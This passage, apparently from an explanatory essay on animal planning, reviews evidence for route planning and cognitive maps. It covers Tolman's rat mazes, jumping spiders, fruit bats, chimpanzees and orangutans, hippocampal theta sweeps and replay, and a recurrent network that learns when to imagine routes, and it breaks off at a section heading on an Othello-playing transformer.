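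Success in that test would be good evidence that the jay represents where it will be in the morning and uses this to choose. As with Test 2 of the two-room example, it wouldn't show whether the jay planned while holding the nut or during an earlier rest.

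## Route planning in mazes and in the wild

An animal that can plan should be able to find a route to food that it has never practised. This is hard to demonstrate because an animal can also reach a distant goal by simpler methods that don't require a map of its surroundings. *Animal navigation without mental representation* describes three of them. In *beaconing*, the animal heads for something it can sense, such as a tree. In *route following*, it retraces a series of remembered turns. In *path integration*, it keeps track of how far and in which direction it has travelled, so that it can go straight back to where it started. Desert ants may do this by counting their steps.

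### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their wrong turns. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* shows the results. Group 1 found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Group 2 never found food and made many errors. Group 3 found food only from day 11 onwards. Its errors fell sharply on day 12 and stayed low. Ormrod (2008) concludes that Group 3 must have been learning as much as Group 1 during the first ten days, although its behaviour didn't show it. Tolman called this *latent learning*.

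The rats improved after finding food once, which is evidence against the simplest kind of cached value. Under the one-step rule given earlier, a rat's first run to food would raise only the value of the last stretch of maze, and the improvement would then spread back about one junction per run. But a successor representation could explain the faster improvement, because the layout stayed the same and only the value of the end changed, as in Test 1 of the two-room example. Replaying old runs between day 11 and day 12 could also explain it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rats store something about the layout of a maze than that they search through that layout at a junction.

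Tolman argued against stimulus-response theories, which held that learning strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* says that proponents of these theories liked to compare learning to a telephone switchboard. Many textbooks treat latent learning as a refutation of this view. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 of them and objected to the claims that the experiments prove that learning needs no reward, that behavioural theories can't explain the results, and that a cognitive map is the only explanation left.

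Jensen's objection has some force. Getting out of the maze may itself have rewarded the rats that got no food. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* also explains that Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, distinguished the strength of a habit from drive and incentive. On such a theory, Group 3 could have slowly formed the right habits during the first ten days but performed them reliably only once there was food.

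### The sunburst maze

Tolman's best-known evidence for a map came from a different experiment, which he published with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes it and reviews every published attempt to repeat it. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table and follow a winding runway to food, with a lamp shining from behind the food. After five full runs, the experimenters blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took path 6. Chance was about 8%, because the experimenters didn't count the six paths on the far left.

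In a 1948 article, Tolman presented this as evidence that the rats had learned a "wider comprehensive map", and the term *cognitive map* comes from that article. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the article in the light of later psychology badly distorts its meaning. But later researchers did treat the shortcut as a test of whether an animal has an internal map, and on that test the result has held up poorly. Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 experiments in 13 studies, including the original, and sorted them by the path that animals chose most often above chance:

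| Preferred path | Share of experiments | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the original route | 32% | The animal repeats the trained movement as closely as it can |
| No preference | 26% | The new maze makes it explore, or it is lost |
| The shortcut | 17% | A map, path integration or beaconing |
| A path with no special feature | 13% | None |
| An outermost path | 6% | It follows edges or prefers the dark |
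| A path towards a light | 6% | Beaconing (only in people) |

The replications give little support to critics' long-held suspicion that Tolman's rats simply went towards the lamp. When other experimenters moved the lamp, their rats didn't follow it, and in one circular maze most rats chose paths leading directly away from both the lamp and the food. Path integration doesn't fit the original result well either. A rat that tracks its position by adding up its movements will make small errors, so it should often choose the paths beside the shortcut, but Tolman's rats chose those less often than chance. Duvelle and Grieves find no single feature of the original experiment that explains why its result is so unusual.

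The failed replications don't show that rats lack maps. In a virtual version of the maze, Wilson and Wilson asked people to point to the goal after they had chosen a path. The group that took the shortcut most often pointed no more accurately than the other groups, so the others knew where the goal was and still didn't head straight for it. The test is also informative only if the shortcut is new to the animal, but suddenly adding 18 paths may make a rat anxious or curious instead of hungry.

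Planning also doesn't require the kind of map that the sunburst maze was designed to reveal. *Cognitive maps in the wild*, a paper on howler monkeys, contrasts *Euclidean maps*, which contain the distances and directions between places, with *route-based maps*. Researchers generally treat the two as ends of a continuum. An animal that knew only which paths connect to which could plan a detour along familiar paths, but it would have no reason to choose a path it had never seen. Rearranging a familiar network of paths is therefore a more informative test of offline planning. *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing* mentions an experiment of this general kind, in which rats and people took efficient detours and shortcuts using what the paper calls a predictive map. "Predictive map" is a common name for the successor representation, so even efficient detours may not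 require a full transition model.

### Spiders that look before they walk

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spider, hunts other spiders and often has to move away from its prey to reach a good place to attack. *Extended spider cognition* credits Tarsitano and Jackson, who worked on these detours in the 1990s, with showing experimentally that *Portia* can plan a route. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* describes a typical set-up. The spider stands on a pedestal and can see two trays, one containing prey. It can reach a tray only by climbing a bent metal rod from the ground. It turns its main eyes to one object after another, then climbs down and walks to the rod that leads to the prey, even if that rod is on the opposite side of the arena. It keeps going even though it can't see the prey from the ground.

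*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a 2016 experiment in which Cross and Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider started on a tower overlooking two raised paths with several bends, one leading to a box with a dead spider in it and the other to an empty box. At the foot of the tower, the spider could neither see nor smell the prey. All 15 species chose the path to the prey significantly more often than chance. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a version with lures made from prey spiders at the end of one path and dead leaves of similar size at the end of the other. Water surrounded the platform, and *Portia* avoids water, so the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from the lures.

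These arrangements rule out several simple explanations. Beaconing can't guide a spider to something it no longer senses. Path integration might let a spider keep track of where the prey was as it climbed down, but not work out which path led there. A rule such as "walk towards the side where the prey is" fails when the right path starts on the other side. The dead leaves rule out a strategy of choosing any path with an object at the end.

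A more sophisticated scanning rule could still explain the choices. Suppose the spider looks at the prey, then moves its gaze along whatever is connected to the prey, backtracking whenever it reaches a gap or a dead end. Its gaze will eventually reach the foot of the correct path, and the spider then only has to remember that spot and walk to it. This works however many bends the path has, and the spider never has to imagine walking along either path. The observations fit this rule quite well, since the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees* also quotes a researcher's statement that *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route".

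If the spider follows this rule, it chooses while the whole layout is in view, so it isn't planning offline in the sense used here. It does remember a goal it can no longer see, but that memory is a cued representation, like that of Gärdenfors's cat waiting at a mouse hole. To test for more than a cued representation, an experiment could show the spider the near half of each path from one perch and the far half from another. The spider could then choose correctly only by combining the two views, which it couldn't do by following a continuous line with its eyes.

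### Fruit bats flying between trees

Wild animals already know their surroundings, so researchers can study new routes without putting them in an unfamiliar maze. It is hard, however, to know where an animal has been before, and therefore whether a route is new. For *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats* (2020), Toledo, Shohami and colleagues used small GPS-like devices to track Egyptian fruit bats in Israel's Hula Valley over four years, and also mapped the fruit trees. The dataset, published under the same title in 2020, covers 172 bats and 3,449 bat-nights, with more than 18 million recorded positions. *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre*, a later study in the same valley, reports 13,477 trees, not counting those in orchards, and finds that each bat visits only a few of them and returns to those for weeks.

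TheScienceBreaker's *How does the bat find the tree?*, a summary by members of the team, reports more than 9,000 flights between trees or between a tree and a cave. The flights were nearly straight, even over distances up to 23 kilometres, and the bats seemed to know where they were going as soon as they set off. They also took shortcuts, flying directly between places they had previously reached only from elsewhere. These flights were as straight as the others, and one bat took a shortcut more than five months after tracking began.

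The straight flights are evidence against random search and flying from landmark to landmark, which would usually produce a zigzag. Beaconing is unlikely over many kilometres, though a bat might see a distant hill near its goal. Toledo and colleagues used simulations and further analysis of the flight paths to rule out such alternatives.

Path integration needs a closer look, because a more elaborate form of it can produce shortcuts. Suppose a bat has flown from its cave to tree A, 3 km to the east, and on another night from the cave to tree B, 4 km to the north. If it has stored both trips as distances east and north, it can find the way from A to B by subtraction:

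$$\overrightarrow{AB} = (0,4) - (3,0) = (-3,4)$$

The bat should fly 5 km in a straight line to a point 3 km west and 4 km north. A bat that can do this knows more than an ant that only knows the way home. It has stored the positions of at least two places relative to a third and can combine them, so it already has a simple Euclidean map. Path integration alone can't correct for being moved by someone else. A desert ant carried to a new place runs in the direction that would have led home from the old one. This is why Toledo and colleagues also moved some of their bats. An animal that heads for its goal after such a move must have worked out where it is from its surroundings.

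Goldshtein and colleagues used the same method with a much smaller bat, Kuhl's pipistrelle. In *Acoustic cognitive map-based navigation in echolocating bats*, they moved wild bats, interfered with their vision, sense of smell and magnetic sense, and tracked them as they flew home. The bats could identify where they were and travel several kilometres using only echolocation, even though it works only over short distances. Neither path integration nor a beacon at the roost easily explains this.

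The fruit bats' shortcuts may not have been new to them. Toledo's team knew where a bat had flown only since it had been carrying a device, so an adult could have learned the route years earlier. Lee Harten and colleagues addressed this in a separate study, also published in 2020, by tracking fruit bat pups from their first flights outdoors. The pups took shortcuts too, and because the researchers knew their whole flying history, practice on those routes is a much less plausible explanation.

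The bats provide better evidence of a map than Tolman's rats did, but it is less clear that they plan routes. A bat that knows the direction of a tree can fly there without working through a sequence of steps if nothing is in the way. Choosing which tree to visit is harder. In 2024, Harten and colleagues reported that fruit bats take account of how long it has been since they last visited a tree, and interpreted this as part of the bats' future-oriented behaviour. But the timing alone could come from a running record of visits, like the one jays may keep of their caches.

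Other animals depend more on established routes. According to *Wild cognition*, tracking over several hundred days showed that chacma baboons and bearded capuchins use a network of routes to find food, while African elephants and Egyptian fruit bats take unique routes through familiar areas. Long, straight flights alone don't show which kind of map an animal uses. *Spaceborne and UAV-LiDAR reveal hammer-headed bat preference for intermediate canopy height* reports directed flights over several kilometres in an African rainforest, but suggests that the bats may move between conspicuous features such as rocky hills.

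### Chimpanzees that leave early

Planning a journey may include deciding when to leave, if an animal competes for food. Ripe figs don't last long, and many animals want them. Karline Janmaat and colleagues reported in 2014 that wild chimpanzees left their sleeping nests earlier when they were going to eat figs rather than other fruit, but only if the fig trees were far away. In *What animals do not do or fail to find*, Janmaat adds that the chimpanzees reached distant and nearby figs at about the same time of day. She concludes that they left early to make up for the longer journey.

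Several simpler explanations don't fit this pattern. If chimpanzees just got up earlier in the fig season, they would also leave early for nearby figs. If an early start simply let them get further before eating, early departures should also go with longer distances for other fruit. The chimpanzees couldn't have been beaconing if the figs were out of sight and smell of the nest, although a field study can't check that for every tree.

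Cached values are harder to exclude. A chimpanzee might have learned from past rewards to leave a certain sleeping area early when the figs are ripe, without thinking about the journey. This explanation would be less plausible if the chimpanzees also left early from new nest sites, or for trees that had only recently begun to fruit. The finding still suggests that something about a distant tree influences what a chimpanzee does before it sets off. The motive may be present hunger, which would make this immediate planning in Gärdenfors's terms. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* describes chimpanzees that collect tools for a particular termite nest before they reach it. It treats this as planning for at least a current need, and leaves open whether the chimpanzees also anticipate later needs.

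### Orangutans that call before they travel

Adult male orangutans with cheek pads give loud calls that carry more than a kilometre, and they face in one direction throughout each call. Females often stay within earshot of the dominant male, which probably protects them from harassment by other males. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, asked whether the direction of the call shows where the male will travel.

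Observers in a Sumatran swamp forest followed male orangutans on foot from one night's nest to the next. They mapped each male's position every half hour and measured the direction of his calls with a compass. The analysis covers 1,169 calls by 15 males over 320 days. For each position after a call, van Schaik and colleagues measured the angle between the direction of the call and the direction the male had travelled since. The angle would average 90° if the two were unrelated, but it was significantly smaller for eight hours after the first spontaneous call of the day. Calls in response to a disturbance, such as a falling tree or a rival, predicted the male's direction for only about three and a half hours.

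The evidence for planning ahead comes from 41 spontaneous calls that males gave shortly before going to sleep. The direction of these calls predicted the direction of travel better than chance, though only loosely, until four o'clock the next afternoon, about 22 hours later. At noon on half of the days, the male was within 53° of the direction he had called in, compared with 29% of days if he had moved at random.

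To check whether the male was simply continuing in the direction he was already travelling, van Schaik and colleagues looked at 18 evening calls that differed by more than 45° from his direction during the last hour before nesting. These calls didn't predict his direction significantly in the early morning, but they did from noon until three o'clock. Calls the next morning can't explain the result either, because it held when the male gave no new call before nine. It also seems unlikely that something near the nest reminded the males which way to go, because they often made a detour in the first hour, probably to eat, and later resumed the direction of the call without going back to where they had called.

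This makes path integration back to a starting point an unlikely explanation. The males' destinations also changed from day to day, which is evidence against a single fixed route, but a male might still have a large set of habitual routes and have already settled into one by evening. The statistics also call for some caution, because one dominant male gave 30 of the 41 evening calls, and the researchers tested the angle at ten different times without correcting for multiple tests, even though a male's position at one hour depends heavily on his position an hour earlier.

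The females seem to have used the information. In 13 cases where the male hadn't called again before eight in the morning, females set off a median of 30° from the direction in which they had heard him the night before. But they could have done this by remembering where the call came from, without understanding it as an announcement of his plans.

If the interpretation of van Schaik and colleagues is right, the male keeps a distant goal in mind through a night's sleep and a detour for food. That would be a detached representation, used for the next day's travel instead of an immediate need. But he could choose the destination out of habit and find the way as he went, so the calls are better evidence that he remembers where he is going than that he has compared routes.

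## Recordings of brain activity during route choice

Recordings from place cells can show which places an animal's brain represents before it sets off, including places it then doesn't visit. Most of these recordings come from rats in mazes. From behavior alone, an observer following a male orangutan can't tell whether he compared several routes the evening before or remembered where he was going.

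### Reading a position from place cells

The researcher first records many place cells while a rat walks around, and works out how fast each cell fires on average at each position. To decode a later moment, the researcher counts each cell's spikes in a short window of time and asks which position would make those counts most likely. Suppose cell *i* has an average rate of *fᵢ(x)* at position *x* and fires *nᵢ* times in a window of length τ. If the cells fire independently, their counts vary randomly around the average (following a Poisson distribution) and every position is equally likely at the outset, then

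$$P(x \mid n_1, n_2, \dots) \propto \prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\; e^{-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, and another cell does the reverse. In a 50-millisecond window, the first cell fires twice and the second doesn't fire. The exponential term is the same for both arms because the two rates add up to 22 spikes a second in each, so the odds in favour of the left arm are (20/2)², or 100 to 1.

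The calculation does not use the rat's actual position. While the rat walks, the decoded position usually matches the real one, and researchers use this agreement to check the method. At other times, the decoded position moves ahead of the rat or appears in a different part of the maze. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008), showed that firing that had looked like noise could be explained as coherent representations of other places, typically when the rat was at a feeder or a choice point.

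A decoder returns a position even for random spikes. Researchers therefore scramble the data, for instance by swapping the cells' identities, and count how often the scrambled data yield an equally good path.

The decoded position differs from the animal's actual position in two situations, during theta sweeps and during replay. When a rat is moving or attentive, its hippocampus shows the *theta rhythm*, an oscillation of roughly 6 to 12 cycles a second. Within each cycle, firing passes from cells for places at or behind the rat to cells for places ahead of it, which is called a *theta sweep*. Replay occurs mostly when the animal is resting or asleep, during *sharp-wave ripples*, which are short bursts of much faster oscillation (150 to 250 cycles a second). Johnson describes a rat sitting at a feeder while the decoded position ran through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds. The rat needed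 10 to 12 seconds to run the same course, so the replay was about 50 times faster.

### Sweeps at the choice point

In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a junction sometimes pauses and looks back and forth before it chooses. They called this *vicarious trial and error*. The name implied that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*), but for decades nobody could check whether it was.

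In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from CA3, a region of the hippocampus, while rats ran two mazes. One had four T-junctions in a row, with food on only one side in each session, and six rats learned the correct route within a few laps in each of 21 sessions. The other had a single junction, where a tone told the rat which side would have food, and two rats learned it over 15 sessions. As a rat decided, the position decoded from this activity swept forward down one path and then down the other. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it. Johnson adds that the sweeps accompanied vicarious trial and error and depended on the task and on the rat's experience with it.

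*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) later found that representations of two upcoming paths alternated regularly at 8 cycles a second, with each lasting about 125 milliseconds. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths in real time*, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the junction but didn't appear to control directly which path they took. That makes sense if the sweeps supply the options and another process selects one, since strict alternation gives both paths equal time. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found that ordinary place-related firing in both regions predicted the rat's turn well above chance while it was still on the stem that both routes share.

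Sweeps also vary with the goal. *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015) describes an experiment in which rats ran laps of a circular track with three feeders and could stop at a feeder or run on to a later one. The sweeps reached further ahead when the rat was heading to a more distant feeder. Position alone can't explain this, because the rat passed through the same places on short and long trips. Something similar happens with nonspatial events. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* reports that firing within theta cycles reflected the order of events that the animal couldn't perceive at the time, and that this was linked to correct judgements about the order.

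On an ordinary track a rat usually faces its goal and walks towards it, so a sweep towards the goal might only reflect the direction of movement. Yu, Ji and colleagues (*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, 2026) separated goal direction from movement direction using the Honeycomb maze, which is made of many small platforms. The rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, the rat steps onto one, and the process repeats until the rat reaches an unmarked goal. It often has to move sideways or away from the goal to get there.

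Across 137,651 sweeps from five rats, sweep direction matched the direction of the goal more closely than it matched the rat's movement or head direction. When the experimenters changed the goal for four of the rats, the sweeps favoured the new goal over the old one. In the last five seconds of the wait, the sweeps also pointed at the goal more consistently before correct choices than before incorrect ones, after a correction for distance to the goal. This last result is the most relevant to planning but the weakest statistically (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test on five animals). *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples without Place Field Accumulation or Goal-Oriented Theta Sequences* conflicts with it to some degree, because it reports no goal-oriented theta sequences.

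If the result of Yu and colleagues holds, the sweeps represent a remembered place that no visible marker identifies. This is good evidence that the sweeps don't depend on the present stimulus, but weaker evidence of planning in Gulz's sense, which requires representing the actions that lead to the goal. During the wait, the rats didn't yet know which platforms would rise, so the sweeps couldn't have shown the next step. Yu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between sweep direction and the direction the rat moved next. On this maze, the sweeps seem to indicate only the direction of the goal. The rats of Johnson and Redish come closer to considering actions, because the decoded position moved along paths that they could take.

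### Replay that runs to the goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for planning during ripples. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a 2-by-2-metre open arena with 36 wells. On every other trip, the chocolate was in a well called Home, which the experimenters moved each day. On the trips in between, it was in a well that the rat couldn't predict. The unpredictable well never repeated in the first 19 trials of a day, so each trip back to Home in those trials joined a start and a goal that the rat had not yet connected that day. The rats reached Home faster and by shorter paths than they reached the unpredictable wells, which shows that they remembered where Home was.

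Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once and found 2,028 sequences that traced smooth paths through the arena. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat paused away from Home, they ended at Home more often than at any other well, and they lay close to the path the rat was about to take. This was also true of the new combinations in the first 19 trials. The rats didn't tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences can't simply have represented what was in front of them. Before trips to places other than Home, the sequences again matched the coming path, and they represented Home less.

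The match on new combinations resembles what Test 2 of the two-room example requires, since the rat had to combine two places it knew separately. But in an open arena, as in the fruit bats' straight flights, the animal only has to know the direction. Pfeiffer and Foster said they didn't know whether the sequences could be used to find routes around barriers.

John Widloski and David Foster studied this in 2022 by rearranging the barriers in an arena. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze by layout-conforming replay of place cells* summarises their finding that the replayed paths conformed to the layout and adapted when it changed. Most place cells kept their old firing locations, so the new paths didn't come from a wholesale change in where the cells fired. A successor representation learned in the old layout would not include the new barriers, so the rats probably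 had some up-to-date knowledge of which places connect.

Replay that avoids walls shows that the rat's brain has registered the walls, but not that it is working out a route to a goal during the ripple. The same model paper explains that earlier network models of replay connect place cells more strongly the closer together their places are, so activity would spread across a thin wall. If the connections instead reflected walking distance, activity would spread around the wall without any comparison of routes. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* reproduces the adaptation to moved barriers in another way. Its simulated replay draws on a stored representation of how places connect, which the modellers update directly whenever a barrier moves.

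Replay may also represent a route the animal has never taken. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats could see part of a maze but not enter it. After they watched food arrive there, their place cells fired during rest in the same order as they later did when the rats walked through it. Reviewers pointed out that the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards, which is odd if they represent a desired path to food, and that earlier experiments had found such anticipatory sequences even when the animals had not seen the place beforehand.

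### Replay that doesn't predict the choice

When a rat returns to the same well many times a day, it may replay that well because it is about to go there or because it has often found food there. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) describes a task that separates these reasons. One of eight maze arms held a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved without warning to another arm, and the rat had to search for it. Before each choice, the rat stopped at a home port and then held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

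The four rats did the task well. Between 35% and 47% of their ripples represented a part of the maze other than the one they were in. Before a choice, the rats replayed the arm that had held the reward in the previous round more often than chance. While they were searching, that arm accounted for about 20% of these distant replays, against the 12.5% expected if all eight arms were equally likely. They replayed the arm they were about to choose only slightly more often than chance, and this increase wasn't consistent across animals. They replayed the arm they had just visited less often than chance.

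Replay barely predicted individual choices. On average, the rats replayed the upcoming arm less than once per trial. Two rats replayed it equally often before correct and incorrect choices, and the other two replayed it more often before mistakes. When a statistical classifier used the number of replays of each kind to distinguish correct from incorrect trials, its accuracy was at or near chance. Rats were no more or less likely to visit the old goal after replaying it, which also counts against the idea that such replay is a reminder to stay away.

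Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay maintains memories, especially of places that have often given reward or that the rat hasn't visited for a while. They suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats may have replayed Home more than other places because they had found chocolate there so many times. In Gillespie and colleagues' own task, replay of the current goal increased as the rewards added up. They also suggest that the apparent match between replay and future paths may arise because rats tend not to replay the path they have just taken.

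That accounts for much of Pfeiffer and Foster's result but probably not all of it. A history of reward doesn't explain why, when the rat was going somewhere other than Home, the sequences matched its coming path and Home appeared in them less. Avoiding the last path would push the sequences away from one direction, but it doesn't seem specific enough to concentrate them around the direction the rat was about to take.

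The two tasks also differ in whether the rat has to work out a route. The rats in the eight-arm maze had to remember which arm to visit, but once they knew it, the route was obvious. A negative result there is therefore weaker evidence about replay in places where the rat must work out a route.

### What is worth replaying

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a theory in 2018 on which planning and memory updating are the same operation. Each replayed step updates a stored value, as in Dyna, and the brain should choose the step that will do most to increase future reward. The value of replaying an action *a* in state *s* is a product of two terms:

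$$\text{value of replay}(s,a) = \text{gain}(s,a) \times \text{need}(s)$$

*Gain* is the extra reward the animal would collect at *s* because the update changes what it does there. *Need* is the expected discounted number of future visits to *s*, which the successor representation stores.

Suppose an animal has stored values of 10 for left and 6 for right, and always takes the higher. It discovers that the right-hand room now contains something worth 14. A replay that raises the stored value of right to 14 changes the animal's choice, so it gains an extra 4 per visit. If the animal expects the equivalent of two more visits to the junction, the replay is worth 8. A replay that raised right only from 6 to 8 would not change the choice and, taken alone, would be worth nothing.

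The theory predicts that an animal about to set off will mostly replay the places ahead, where need is high. After an unexpected reward, it should replay backwards from the reward, because gain is highest for the steps leading there. So the same rule can produce sequences that look like either plans or memories.

Gillespie and colleagues doubt that the theory fits their rats. The animals changed their behaviour within a few trials of the reward moving, but replay of the old goal continued through at least two further rounds. The experimenters also chose each new goal from the arms that hadn't yet served in that session, so an old goal was unlikely to be rewarded again soon, and replaying it should have brought almost no gain. A defender of the theory could answer that stored values fade and need refreshing, or that the rats hadn't worked out how the goals were chosen, but both replies add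 assumptions to explain this one result.

Both readings of replay can be right if they apply at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found both patterns in people. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths increased when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no action was imminent, replay favoured paths the person had recently visited less often. Timing can't be the whole explanation for rats, because Gillespie's animals showed the memory pattern before their choices too.

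Gillespie and colleagues suggest a different division of roles, in which replay strengthens the map and another process, perhaps theta sweeps, uses it later. Theta sweeps are better aligned with the goal before correct choices, which fits this proposal. Yu and colleagues also found that replay in the Honeycomb maze was goal-directed, but the goal stayed in one place for a whole session and the animals were repeatedly rewarded there, so reward history could explain the replay result.

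Newer evidence suggests that replay helps to build the map. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) re-analysed recordings from a task with a home well and found that a cell's firing map changed exactly where the cell had fired during replay. In a maze of four rooms, new place fields emerged after replay at a recently locked door. Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, found that when rats learned to avoid certain arms, cells whose firing locations changed took part in replay more than cells whose locations stayed the same. Such replay would still contribute to planning, by preparing a transition model in advance.

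### Blocking ripples and controlling the represented place

All of the results so far are correlations. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) lists as one possible explanation that replay is an incidental reflection of groups of cells that were already connected. Testing whether replay matters requires interfering with it.

In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats on a W-shaped track. The rats had to alternate between the two outer arms, returning to the central arm each time. To choose correctly on the way out, a rat had to remember which outer arm it had visited last. On the way back, it always had to go to the centre. The experimenters detected each ripple as it began and cut it short with a brief electrical pulse. These rats had trouble with the outward choice but not with the return. Control rats received the same pulses slightly later,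 after the ripple had ended, so the pulses alone did not explain the difficulty.

The experiment shows that something about awake ripples contributes to learning a choice that depends on recent memory. It doesn't show that the rats were considering the two arms during the ripples, partly because the pulse removes the whole ripple, whatever it represents. Disrupting the ripples might instead have made the rats lose their record of the last trip, or kept them from learning how the arms were related. Gillespie and colleagues prefer the second kind of explanation, and point out that disruption experiments have mostly found effects while rats were still learning.

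Not every new route depends on the hippocampus, either. The result stated in the title of *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) fits the unimpaired return trips on the W-track. An animal may need the hippocampus when the goal has recently changed, as in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, but not once other parts of the brain have learned the goal's location.

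In 2023, Chongxi Lai and colleagues tested whether rats could control the position decoded from their hippocampal activity. The rats first ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena to goals marked by a tall landmark, while a computer learned to decode their virtual location from hippocampal firing. The experimenters then disconnected the treadmill. In one task, the rat moved through the arena only if its place cells represented a different location, and it reached the goals this way. In another, the rat's viewpoint stayed fixed and an object moved to the decoded position. The rats brought the object to the goal and could keep it near there for many seconds.

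A theta sweep lasts a fraction of a second, so it could be an automatic by-product of the rhythm. Keeping the representation of a distant place active for seconds to get a reward is much better evidence of control. It also shows that the rat can represent a place without being there or running towards it. But the landmark was in view, so the representation may have been cued in Gärdenfors's sense. A version of the task in which the rat had to move the object to a remembered, unmarked place would test detachment more directly.

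In this experiment, the computer read the rats' representations and the reward depended on them. This showed that the rats could produce a representation of a distant place, but not that they consult such representations when choosing between two arms. Neither Jadhav's team nor Lai's changed the content of a sweep or replay, for example from the left arm to the right, to test whether the choice changed with it.

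### Hidden seeds and future cursor moves

The jays' behaviour did not show what form their record of a cache takes. In a 2024 study, Selmaan Chettih and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of another food-caching bird, the black-capped chickadee. Each time a bird hid a seed, a small and apparently arbitrary set of neurons fired briefly, a pattern the team called a *barcode*. The barcodes for different caches were unrelated, even when the sites were close together and place cells responded to them similarly. When the bird retrieved a seed, the barcode for that cache reappeared.

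This suggests that the brain stores a separate label for each event alongside its map of places, which would let a bird keep its memories of many similar caches distinct. The finding is limited evidence of decoupling because the barcode returned when the bird was at the site taking the seed, so the place could have prompted it. To plan a trip to a cache, the bird would have to reactivate something like the barcode while it was elsewhere. The recordings also don't show that the barcode guides the search.

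Recordings from monkeys provide clearer evidence that the brain can represent several future steps at once. In a 2006 study by Hajime Mushiake and colleagues, monkeys moved a cursor through an on-screen maze to a goal three moves away. They controlled the cursor by turning handles, and the experimenters changed which hand movement produced which cursor movement. Before the first move, the activity of some neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, already reflected that move, while the activity of others reflected the second or third. Most of this activity corresponded to the direction the cursor would move rather than to the movement of the arm.

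The change of controls shows that these states weren't simply commands to the muscles. A neuron that represents "third move, upwards" before the first move begins stands for something that is neither present nor tied to one bodily response. But trained monkeys see many similar mazes, so they may have recalled the three moves instead of working them out. Testing the monkeys on unfamiliar mazes would help, as would disrupting only the activity for the last step and checking whether the first choice changes.

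### A network that learns when to stop and imagine

Imagining a route takes time that an animal could use to move, so a planner also has to decide when planning is worth the time. Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar addressed this in 2024 with a *recurrent neural network*, whose activity at each moment feeds into its activity at the next. They used rewards to train it on many small mazes with different walls. In each maze, it had to find a hidden goal and then return to it from new starting points as often as it could before time ran out.

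At every step, the network could either move or imagine a route. An imagined route was a sequence of actions drawn from the network's current tendencies, along with the places it predicted those actions would lead. The simulation then fed the action sequence back to the network as an additional input, along with whether the imagined route had reached the goal. Imagining a route took time, but less than a real step.

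The network learned to imagine routes when this was useful, for example when it was far from the goal. People playing the same game paused longer in the same situations. The network became more likely to follow an imagined route that reached the goal and less likely to follow one that didn't. This is decision-time planning, because the imagined route influenced the next choice by changing the network's activations while its weights stayed the same. In Mattar and Daw's theory, by contrast, replay changes stored values. Jensen and colleagues also found similarities between the imagined routes and replay in Widloski and Foster's rats.

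This model could explain how replay affects the next choice without always predicting it, because an imagined route that misses the goal should turn the animal away from that route. Gillespie's rats are still hard for the model to explain, since replaying an arm made them neither more nor less likely to choose it. Jensen and colleagues also built in the network's ability to generate a route and feed it back, so training taught the network only when to use that ability and what to do with the result.

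## Internal boards and maps in trained networks

In an artificial neural network, researchers can alter the content of one representation, a change missing from the rat experiments. They can also read every activation and run the network again to see what it does after the change. The best-studied example is a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

### A board recovered from a list of moves

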